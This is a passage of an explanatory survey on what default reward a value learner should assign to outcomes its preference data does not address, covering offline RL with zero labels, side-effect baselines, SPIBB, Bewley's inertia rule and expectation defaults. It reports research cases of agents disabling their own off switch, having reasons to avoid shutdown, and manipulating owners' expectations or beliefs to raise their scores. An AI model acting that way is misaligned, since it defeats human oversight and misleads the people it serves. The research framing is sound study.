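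| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled expert data with zero rewards helped greatly, even though those rewards were wrong. When the labelled data was medium-quality and the unlabelled data was random, zero rewards made the agent much worse, while true rewards would have improved it. When the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data was medium-quality, adding the unlabelled data made the agent worse with either zero or true rewards, so wrong rewards were not the cause.

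The method also worked when a simulated arm had to open and close doors and drawers. The average success rate was 56% when the unlabelled data was labelled zero, 33% with the labelled data alone and 41% with a reward model that predicted the missing labels. About 60% of the unlabelled data had succeeded at the task, so more than half of the zeros were wrong.

But zero was the lowest score in these experiments, not a neutral one. In the door and drawer tasks, success earned 1 and everything else earned 0. Yu and colleagues fill in the lowest reward the task allows, which they call zero because a designer can always shift the scale. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, they would fill in −10. Their method therefore scores unlabelled steps as if nothing good happened in them, which is much less generous than indifference.

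Wrong labels can also leave the agent's ranking of actions intact. Suppose move A earns 1 and move B earns 0.5, and one in ten records of each has its true label while the rest are labelled zero. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so A still looks twice as good as B. If only one in a hundred records of A has its true label, A's average falls to 0.01 and B looks better. Yu and colleagues' analysis implies that zero labels do no harm when the labelled and unlabelled data cover the same behaviour in the same proportions. A label equal to the lowest possible reward can't be an overestimate, but a predicted reward can. They suggest that predicted rewards did worse than zeros because an agent seeks out the steps whose rewards the model has overestimated.

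Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced all the logged rewards with either zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents in all. On several Hopper datasets, the agents still learned to hop, often better than the agents that had produced the data and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

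Li and colleagues trace this to cautious algorithms and helpful data. Offline algorithms penalise actions that lead outside the log, because the agent can't check what would happen there. The Hopper log stops whenever the robot falls over, so the agent can remain within the log for long only by staying upright. The researchers call this a survival instinct. It resembles the survival bias of imitation learners, but it comes from a penalty on the unknown rather than a positive reward at every step.

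A grid containing a key and some lava illustrates the mechanism. The true reward is +1 for the key and −1 for the lava. Episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. With every reward set to zero, the cautious algorithm still went to the key, because that was the surest way to stay in states the data covered. An agent that copied the actions in the data failed.

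The effect disappeared when the data was less helpful. In another running task, HalfCheetah, every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so good behaviour doesn't produce longer episodes than bad behaviour. With wrong rewards, agents there mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. When the data contained a wide variety of behaviour, agents could stay within it and still behave badly, so they generally needed the true rewards to choose well. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased in the wrong direction, in which case even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

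Li and colleagues' explanation removes most of the conflict with the omitted-attributes theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent can push the world into any state the constraint allows, whereas an offline agent avoids states missing from its log because its algorithm in effect treats them as bad. The zeros therefore apply only to behaviour someone has already tried, often with a competent agent or a person in control. In the aquarium example, every recorded cleaning run left the pump plugged in, so an offline agent would probably leave it plugged in even if its reward function gave the aquarium no weight. An agent that learns by trial and error lacks this protection, and Li and colleagues note that such agents are known to be sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

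Later research has improved on zero labels without overturning this explanation. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that zero labels introduce a constant bias into the reward. They instead train several reward models on the labelled data and give each unlabelled step the reward

$$\max(\mu - k\sigma,\ 0),$$

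where $\mu$ is the models' average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree and $k$ sets the degree of caution. With $k = 1$, a step with an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1 gets 0.7, and a step with the same average and a spread of 0.9 gets 0. Hu and colleagues report that this method did significantly better than zero labels. It falls back to zero when labelled data is scarce or very different from the unlabelled data, so zero remains the default for the steps about which the learner knows least. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also fills in estimated rewards in place of zeros.

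The survival instinct has also changed how researchers test value learners. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents on the same three kinds of wrong reward and considers a dataset unsuitable for testing preference learning if those agents still perform well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for an agent trained on zero rewards and one trained on the true rewards, and notes that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards when all the data comes from experts. On such data, an agent can behave well even if its reward model has learned nothing about what people want.

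## What happens if the default is to keep things as they are?

People have spent a long time improving the world, so arbitrary changes to it are risky. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, a robot can learn what they want from those surroundings before anyone tells it anything. The present state would then contain information that the preference data lacks, which is a better reason to keep things as they are by default than caution alone.

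### Reading preferences from a room

In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door. A vase stands on the direct route, and her instructions don't mention it. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this thought into a calculation. The robot takes a candidate set of weights $\theta$ for features such as broken vases, carpets and doors. It works out how Alice would behave if those were her preferences, assuming that she usually but not always picks the better action. Then it adds up the probabilities of all the paths she could have taken over the past $T$ steps that end with the room as the robot found it, $s_0$:

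$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{paths ending in } s_0} p(\text{path} \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm adjusts the weights until this probability, combined with a prior, is as high as possible. Finally, it adds the learned weights to the reward function Alice wrote.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. Someone indifferent to the vase has an even chance of hitting it on each crossing, and someone who cares has a 1% chance. The probability that the vase survives all ten crossings is $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%, if she is indifferent and $0.99^{10}$, or 90%, if she cares. A robot that started with even odds and saw the vase intact would be 99.9% sure that she cares. It would learn almost nothing about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

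In the paper's small grid worlds, the robot went round the vase. It also made changes that a rule against change would have blocked. One world had a toy train that stops if nobody gives it a new battery for ten steps. One of the two original batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It delivered the remaining battery, although its instructions mentioned only the door. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since using one up looks much like getting rid of one. In another world, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket and started picking more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

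They compared this robot with one that penalised any difference from the features it first observed. When the train was running along its track, the second robot smashed it at once, because a broken train stays in the same place.

The inference fails when Alice had no opportunity to affect the thing in question. In one room the vase was far from any route she would have taken, so its survival wasn't evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked over it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because it considered routes that would have taken her past it. The algorithm also depends on a reasonable guess at how long she has been there. If the robot thinks she has had 100 steps and sees only two apples in the basket, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. It would also learn nothing about people's preferences from the oxygen in the air, because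 people didn't put it there.

A blunt rule against change protects both the oxygen and the distant vase. The two robots in the comparison that penalised change avoided the distant vase without inferring what Alice wanted. Inferring what she wanted also required hand-written features and a complete model of how the room works, which a robot in a real house would not have.

### The frame problem

The problem of listing everything that should stay the same is older than value learning. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a program reasoning about actions must be given facts about what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If it is given only the rule that painting a box makes it red, it can't infer that the box is still in the same room. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) points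 out that a reward designer has the same problem, since she would have to consider every aspect of the world that the agent should not affect.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a task part and an environment part. A designer can usually write the task part, because she is thinking about the task. The environment part covers everything else, and a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for it.

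The parallel with the frame problem is inexact. Painting a box leaves most facts about a room unchanged, so a program that assumes nothing else changes will nearly always be right. But whether those facts *should* stay the same depends on what people want, and in a house that nobody has cleaned for a year, many of them should change.

### Three baselines and their failures

To penalise change, a designer has to say what counts as no change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the reward

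$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their preferred $d$, relative reachability, is the average amount by which states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. A simpler measure asks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. One broken vase already brings that penalty to its maximum, so the agent can break ninety-nine more for free.

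Researchers have used three baselines, and each goes wrong in a different way.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In Krakovna and colleagues' test of this baseline, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Suppose that eating the sushi makes half of all states unreachable and that $\beta$ is 10. The agent then loses 5 points per step for something the customer did. Taking the sushi away to avoid this penalty is called interference. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

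The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. In the next test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is safe, because the vase breaks in the baseline. If the agent lifts the vase off at step 3 of 20 and leaves it there, it loses about 17 points. If it puts the vase straight back, it keeps the 50 points and loses only one or two. The agent did put the vase back under several versions of the penalty, but not under those that counted only states it could never reach again, because lifting the vase off doesn't make any state unreachable.

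Lindner and colleagues trace this behaviour, called offsetting, to a gap in the task reward. The designer rewarded lifting the vase but forgot to reward its survival, which was the reason for lifting it. Its survival therefore had a weight of zero, as under the neutral default, and the penalty for change outweighed it.

The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back. But if an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent isn't penalized for it. To catch such delayed effects, designers have the agent simulate what would happen if it stopped acting now and compare that with what would have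 happened if it had stopped one step earlier.

Even this repair misses some cases. In the 2020 paper, an agent has to open a front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the step it takes to close the door. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts a broken vase and the agent loses 10 points. From then on, the vase breaks in the baseline too. Closing the door would lose another point without recovering the 10, so the agent leaves it open. Under the inaction baseline, the door never opened and the vase is whole, so the agent closes the door, losing 1 point to avoid losing 10.

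| Baseline | Leaves the customer's sushi | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction since the start | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction for one step | yes | yes | no |

The results in the sushi and vase columns come from experiments with the version of relative reachability that also counts delays, while the door column follows from the argument alone.

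In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline, and in 2020 they recommended inaction since the start. To prevent offsetting, they proposed in the later paper that the designer reward every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects, and that many tasks have no clear end. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They want a new baseline that would let an agent undo a step it took on the way to its goal, like opening a door, but not the goal itself. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with doing nothing during that window. The agent would then undo its recent side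 effects but leave older changes in place, since people may have made plans that depend on them.

The 2020 paper also gives a test for interference, in which the agent earns only its safety reward and no task reward. If the agent can earn more by departing from the baseline than by following it, the safety reward gives it a reason to interfere. The paper's own safety reward encourages the agent to remain able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode, presumably because many future tasks involve sushi. When the reward counted only tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline, the agent never took it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent took the sushi in 64% of episodes without a baseline and 5% with one. In a harder puzzle, an agent with no safety reward caused 3 side effects per episode, and an agent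 using the network's estimates still caused about 1.

With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled their own off switch, presumably because doing so took no options away. Agents penalized for both losing and gaining options left the switch alone, but such a penalty also discourages improvements.

### Copying the existing policy where data is thin

The status quo can also be a way of behaving, such as the policy a company's robots already follow. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) consider an agent that must improve on such a policy using only a log of its use. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the agent takes that action in that state with the same probability as the existing policy. It can optimise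 among the remaining actions.

Suppose that in one kind of room the existing policy uses a dry mop 60% of the time, a wet mop 30% and a steam cleaner 10%. The log has 40 visits to such rooms, in which these tools were used 24, 12 and 4 times, with average scores of 5, 6 and 9 respectively. An ordinary algorithm would always use the steam cleaner, even though its high average comes from only four trials and may be due to luck. With a threshold of 10 uses, SPIBB keeps the steam cleaner at 10% and gives the other 90% to the wet mop. A variant of SPIBB may use a rarely tried action less often than the existing policy does, but never more often.

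Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy performs at most $\zeta$ worse than the old one, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2\,|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; (\text{estimated improvement}).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts reward at each successive step, and $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A higher threshold makes the guarantee stronger but leaves fewer actions to improve.

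The guarantee is very loose at realistic thresholds. One of their tests has 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a best possible score below 1. With $N = 10$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the first term of the bound is about 181, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of every action the agent may change.

The experiments are better evidence. Laroche and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 random datasets and looked at the worst 1% of results. In the 25-state test, ordinary learning often produced terrible policies because some actions appeared only once or twice, even in large logs, and the agent relied on those few samples. The SPIBB variant still did better than the existing policy, and the version with the guarantee did slightly worse than the variant. A worst-case planner stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data was densest,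 instead of heading for the goal. In a helicopter simulation with a neural network, ordinary learning did worse than the existing policy on average, while SPIBB did better on average and, with a threshold of at least 8, also in the worst 10% of runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a version with a less rigid cut-off, which improved both safety and average performance.

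SPIBB works best when the existing policy is good. In randomly generated problems with a very good existing policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe. When the existing policy was bad, ordinary learning was safe and performed better, and SPIBB was too cautious unless it had a lot of data.

SPIBB's counts measure how well the agent knows an action's effects and recorded rewards, but a value learner would have to count evidence about preferences, and copy what people do wherever that evidence is scarce. A log can contain a thousand examples of moving the aquarium stand and no information about the fish. Language model training takes a cruder approach when it penalises every departure from a reference policy, however much evidence supports the change.

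### Bewley's inertia rule

Economists arrived at a status quo rule from another direction. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he first circulated in 1986, gave this distinction a mathematical form by dropping the assumption that a person can rank any two options. He added an inertia assumption, that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, state the rule as follows. A person holds a set $C$ of probability distributions, all of which she takes seriously, and gives up the status quo $g$ for $f$ only if

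$$E_\mu[u(f)] > E_\mu[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ in } C.$$

Suppose the curtains by the aquarium are half open, and the robot puts the chance that the fish like light between 30% and 70%. Opening the curtains fully is worth 10 if the fish like light and −6 if they don't. The average ranges from −1.2 to 5.2, so it could be negative, and the robot leaves the curtains alone. Installing a dimmable lamp is worth 10 if the fish like light and −2 if they don't. Its average ranges from 1.6 to 6.4, which is positive throughout, so the robot installs it.

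Bewley's uncertainty is about events, but a value learner can apply the same test to the reward functions it still considers plausible. The test then has an advantage over worst-case planning, because it doesn't depend on where each function's zero is set. In the earlier example, adding 20 points to both options under one utility made the worst-case planner switch to the new option. The same addition changes nothing under Bewley's rule, which uses only the gap between the options under each utility. The rule does depend on which option is already in place, but that is a fact about the world, while the zero is arbitrary.

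Bewley's rule also prevents a series of changes from leaving the agent worse off under every view. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes decision makers that combine a "for-all" test like Bewley's with a "for-some" test, which a change passes if it is an improvement under at least one view. Suppose an agent uses only the for-some test and starts with an outcome worth 2 under both of its views. It can move to an outcome worth 0 under the first view and 3 under the second, because that is an improvement under the second. It can then move to one worth 1 under both, because that is an improvement under the first. It is now worse off under both views than when it started. An agent that follows Bewley's rule avoids this because every change it makes is an improvement under every view, including the true one if its set of views contains it.

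Bewley's rule has some odd consequences. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) points out that a mixture of two options can pass the test when neither does alone. Suppose closing the curtains fully is worth −6 if the fish like light and 10 if they don't, and opening them fully is worth the reverse. The robot will do neither, a pattern the reversal test treats as suspicious. But tossing a coin to decide between the two is worth 2 on average whatever the fish like, so the robot should toss the coin. If the result is "open", the robot faces an option it rejects, and it will open the curtains only if it committed beforehand to following the coin. The same paper notes that the rule gives no guidance when several options beat the status quo.

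A larger problem is that a single unlikely reward function is enough to block a change. If the robot's comparisons never cover the aquarium, its plausible reward functions include some on which the owner hates her fish. The robot will never top up a half-empty tank, because doing so would make things worse under those functions. For the robot to be useful, the designer has to exclude unlikely functions, and how cautious the robot is depends on where she sets the cutoff.

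Echenique and colleagues study an even stricter rule, which accepts a new option only if its worst case beats the old option's best case. Suppose the old option is worth 0 under one view and 10 under another, and the new one is worth 2 and 12. Bewley's rule accepts the new option because it is better under both views, but the stricter rule rejects it because 2 is less than 10. The stricter rule may describe people who can't think a choice through case by case. But it would be a bad rule for a value learner, and it would bring back the dependence on zero.

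Ordinary preference data also makes it hard to know how wide the set of views should be. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the learner, since she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. A standard learner would treat her reversals as noise around a tie and favor whichever option had any small bonus. Bewley's rule would keep the present arrangement, but only if she could decline to choose.

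### Whose status quo?

The inference from an intact vase assumes that one person arranged the room. Shah and colleagues mention several people with different goals only as a possible extension. An arrangement often reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to make it. If a landlord keeps a shared house at 16°C, a robot that takes this as the household's preference will side with the landlord against tenants who are cold. Bewley's rule would have the same effect if each view in the set stood for one person's interests, because it would reject a change that gave the tenants 20 points and took 1 from the landlord.

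The default applies only to outcomes the preference data doesn't address, so it stops applying to the temperature once a tenant says she is cold. This is a fair defense of the default for people the learner listens to, but it doesn't help people the learner never asks. They may be badly off even though the baseline value is far above the orthogonal value, because a world can be much better on average than an unrelated one and still be bad for some of the people in it.

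### When the status quo won't stay still

A default of preserving the present state can drift, because the agent's actions change that state. Suppose the robot accidentally breaks the aquarium's filter. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken filter is part of the status quo one step later, so the robot has no reason to fix it. Under the inaction baseline, the robot has a reason to fix it, but would have just as much reason to remove a better filter it had installed a year ago, even if the owner had since bought fish that depend on that filter. Naiff and Goel's limited window reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate either. Drift is less of a worry under Bewley's rule, because the status quo can change only to something that is better under every view.

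An agent also can't keep everything as it is. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that a strong penalty on change would then stop the agent from acting at all, and a weak one would no longer prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the changes it causes. The designer wants a penalty that permits a shifted breeze but forbids a hurricane. Naiff and Goel give the extreme example of an AI that works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial compared with that shift. So the designer still has to specify which changes matter, although avoiding that work was much of the appeal of the default.

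### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a motorway would crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the stepwise baseline always contains a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over driving while the car was moving.

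Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it should be whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. Their version is reasonable in the sushi example, since nobody wants a robot to prevent every event it didn't cause, but much less so when people rely on the agent, as passengers do. SPIBB avoids the problem by copying a policy that already steers, so it requires that such a policy exist.

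In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which the agent did not cause the danger but could end it. They based their grid worlds on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step, and its task reward did not depend on vats or people.

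In the simplest world with a trapped person, the vat stood on the shortest route. An agent trained only on the task reward smashed it to get past, accidentally freeing the person 98.7% of the time. When the researchers added a penalty for side effects, 99.7% of the vats stayed intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. In the three other worlds with a trapped person, agents with this penalty rescued the person at most 0.2% of the time.

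The researchers then added a second reward, for empathy. An agent that enters a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, so it learns from experience that being in one is bad. The empathy reward applies that estimate to the trapped person. With both rewards, agents rescued the person more than 99% of the time. In the simplest world without a trapped person, they still walked around the empty vats, and 99.2% of the vats survived.

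Tong and colleagues designed these small grid worlds so that the goals would conflict, and the agents in them may be a poor guide to more capable ones. But the rescues came from giving the agent an estimate of what being trapped is like for the person inside, not from a better baseline. That estimate would be wrong for anyone whose needs differ from the agent's own.

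## What happens if the default is what was expected?

A passenger expects a car to stay on the road, so an agent that measures outcomes against that expectation would count a crash as a loss. An inaction baseline would miss that loss on a winding road, where doing nothing would also cause a crash. But the expectation default depends on someone's beliefs. If the expectation is the learner's own average, it can be no better than the learner's prior, and if it is what people anticipated, the learner may be able to change it.

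### The learner's own average

A learner with a posterior over reward functions can choose the plan with the highest expected reward, and it doesn't have to evaluate every plan under every reward function to do so. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it can average the reward functions first and then plan as if the average were the true one. The value of a plan $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ is

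$$V_\pi(R) = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,R(s)$$

where $w_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits the plan makes to state $s$, with later visits counting for less. These weights depend on the plan but not on the reward function, so

$$E[V_\pi(R)] = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,E[R(s)].$$

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the result beyond finite lists of states, provided that rewards are bounded and the agent either discounts later rewards or stops earning any after some fixed time.

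Both proofs compare plans that never respond to new evidence about the reward. An agent has a reason to care how uncertain it is about the reward if it can question its owner. Otherwise, only the mean reward matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that using only the mean discards the uncertainty their method was designed to produce.

Comparisons of cleaning runs don't change the robot's prior belief about the aquarium, so the mean stays where the designer set it. The robot gains 2 points of tidiness by unplugging the pump and will do it unless the average harm exceeds 2. With a symmetric prior, such as the even odds of +40 or −40 in the opening section, the robot unplugs the pump whether the stakes are 4 or 4,000. It would leave the pump plugged in only if it gave −40 a probability above 52.5%. With a pessimistic prior, under which the disturbance is worth either −40 or 0, the robot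 leaves the pump plugged in if the probability of harm is above 5%.

The usual priors have a mean of zero or higher, so they are not pessimistic. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution for a learner with no other information, and a bell curve or similar distribution for problems where most states hardly matter. These all have a mean of zero, which amounts to the neutral default. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, they suggest a distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. Their formula is symmetric, so its mean is half the maximum reward. A learner that used it would rate a state it knew nothing about halfway between an ordinary state and the goal.

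A prior can also link states, so that evidence about one changes the expected reward of another. Ramachandran and Amir did this for adventure games, where states that differ in a single fact, such as whether a door is locked, probably have similar rewards. A state the data never addresses then gets its default from the states linked to it, so the default is only as good as the designer's idea of which states are alike.

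The mean also depends on how the candidate reward functions are scaled relative to each other, although the choice of zero does not affect the robot's decision. Suppose the robot gives 60% probability to the disturbance being worth −40 and 40% to its being worth +40. With the 2 points for tidiness, unplugging the pump is worth −38 or +42, which averages −6, so the robot leaves it alone. Comparisons don't determine each candidate's scale, so doubling every score under the second candidate is equally consistent with them. The average then becomes 0.6 × (−38) + 0.4 × 84 = 10.8, and the robot unplugs the pump.

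The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection by Choi and Kim that the best policy for the mean reward can contradict the observed expert's behaviour. Suppose an expert chose A over B, but the learner thinks experts often make mistakes. It gives 90% probability to A being better by 1 point and 10% to B being better by 20. B is then ahead by 1.1 points on average, and is the better bet if the learner's probabilities are right. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns expected reward rather than agreement with the expert. But the 20-point figure came from the prior, so a careless guess about extreme values can outweigh good evidence about ordinary ones.

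### Rewards with a mean of zero

Engineers often shift rewards so that they average zero over the training data. As in the engine example, this can make an agent switch to an option whose score the software leaves at 0.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains the effect for agents that use a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action. These estimates usually start near 0, so adding a positive constant to every reward has the same effect as starting with lower estimates. Untried actions then look worse than they are, and the agent avoids them. Subtracting a positive constant makes untried actions look better than they are, which encourages the agent to try them.

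Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 per step with an average of 5, and each step counts for 1% less than the one before. A known action that leads to 3 points per step is worth 300, so the agent prefers it to an untried action with an estimated value of 0. Subtracting the average from every reward makes the known action worth −200, or −2 per step, while the untried action's estimate stays at 0, so the agent takes the untried action. If the known action led to 8 points per step, the agent would prefer it either way. When rewards average zero, the agent therefore takes an untried action whenever its best known option is below average.

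This would be reasonable if unknown outcomes were average, but in a world that people have improved they are probably worse. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also try the training average as a zero point, but for worst-case planning, where it makes the agent try to match what it would have seen in training.)

### Lowering what people expect

The other version of the default is what people expected. Suppose an agent's score is the value of the outcome plus the gain or loss its owner feels relative to what she expected, with losses counted double, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. An outcome of 60 scores 60 − 2 × 40 = −20 if she expected 100, and 60 + 40 = 100 if she expected 20. The agent can gain 120 points by lowering her expectations from 100 to 20, without improving the outcome.

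While the result is below the owner's expectations, each point of real improvement adds 3 to the score, and each point her expectations drop adds 2. If an hour of work would make the room 10 points better and a short conversation would lower her expectations by 20 points, the work would add 30 to the score and the conversation would add 40. The agent can also score higher by doing a worse job. A result of 40 scores 80 if the owner expected nothing, while a result of 60 scores 60 if she expected 60.

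According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), an agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's actions can affect its utility through that thing. Here, that thing is the owner's expectation. The paper adds that an agent may have such an incentive without acting on it. Experience also gives the owner some protection. If the robot delivers 60 every week, she will come to expect 60 whatever it tells her. But she has no such experience of an unaddressed outcome, so the robot could influence her expectation most there.

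If people give the score before they see the result, the agent gains by raising expectations instead. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) describes an assistant that is paid according to how much its advice improves the result a buyer expects. Product A is always worth 0. Product B has two features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and is worth 2 if both are good and −1 otherwise. Without advice, B is worth −0.25 on average, so the buyer chooses A. The assistant can't lie, but it can leave things out, and it gains by mentioning one good feature whenever B has one. A buyer who thinks the other feature is equally likely to be good or bad expects 0.5 from B and buys it. But the assistant gives this advice in three equally likely cases, in which B is worth 2, −1 and −1. The average is 0, the same as A, so the advice is worthless, even to a buyer who anticipates how the assistant behaves.

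### Fixing the expectation in advance

One remedy is to record the owner's expectation before the agent acts and to use that number throughout. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes a similar design for a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for every click, it has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The paper suggests rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model of the users' original opinions predicts. The model must exclude the effect of changed opinions, so the designer might train it on users who each saw only one post.

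Fixing the expectation used for scoring removes the robot's incentive to mislead the owner, but it also removes an incentive to inform her. Suppose the robot finds a stain that won't come out, so the room can reach only 60, not the 100 the owner expects. A warning would lower her expectation to 60 and spare her the disappointment. But because the score still uses the original expectation of 100, the robot gets −20 whether it warns her or not.

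A fixed standard can also trap people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies agents that can change the beliefs and preferences of the people who judge them. In one example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates this at −100 at first but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. An agent that uses Bob's current standards at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An agent that uses his initial standards will leave him alone if he doesn't believe the theories when they meet, but if he already does, it will keep him believing them and convert him back if he changes his mind.

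Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious. One uses the standards the person would have developed without the agent. It resembles the inaction baseline and does not reward the agent for helping the person develop better standards. Another allows a plan only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. Like Bewley's rule, it can block nearly everything, and in Bob's case it leaves inaction as the only option.

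Unaddressed outcomes pose a more basic difficulty, because the owner may have had no expectations about them. A designer could ask her what she would have expected, but her answer might depend on how the question described the outcome.

### Forecasts hidden in the data

Expectations can influence a learner even if its designer never chose the expectation default. People comparing behaviours usually see short clips that end before the consequences arrive, and they may judge a clip by where they think it leads. Someone comparing two stretches of a chess game will favour the one that ends in a winning position, even though nobody has won yet.

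Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider three models of how people judge clips. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best behaviour would earn on average from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total for taking action $a$ first and behaving in the best way afterwards. For a clip that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$,

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

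$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

Partial return counts only the reward inside the clip. The change in expected return also counts how much better or worse the prospects became. Regret, the measure Knox and colleagues proposed, is added up here decision by decision.

Suppose a vehicle is 10 moves from a goal worth 50, and each move costs 1, so its prospects are worth 40. A coin worth 1 lies two moves away in the wrong direction. A one-way tunnel beside the vehicle leads to a point either 3 or 19 moves from the goal, with equal probability. Each clip shows two moves.

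| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
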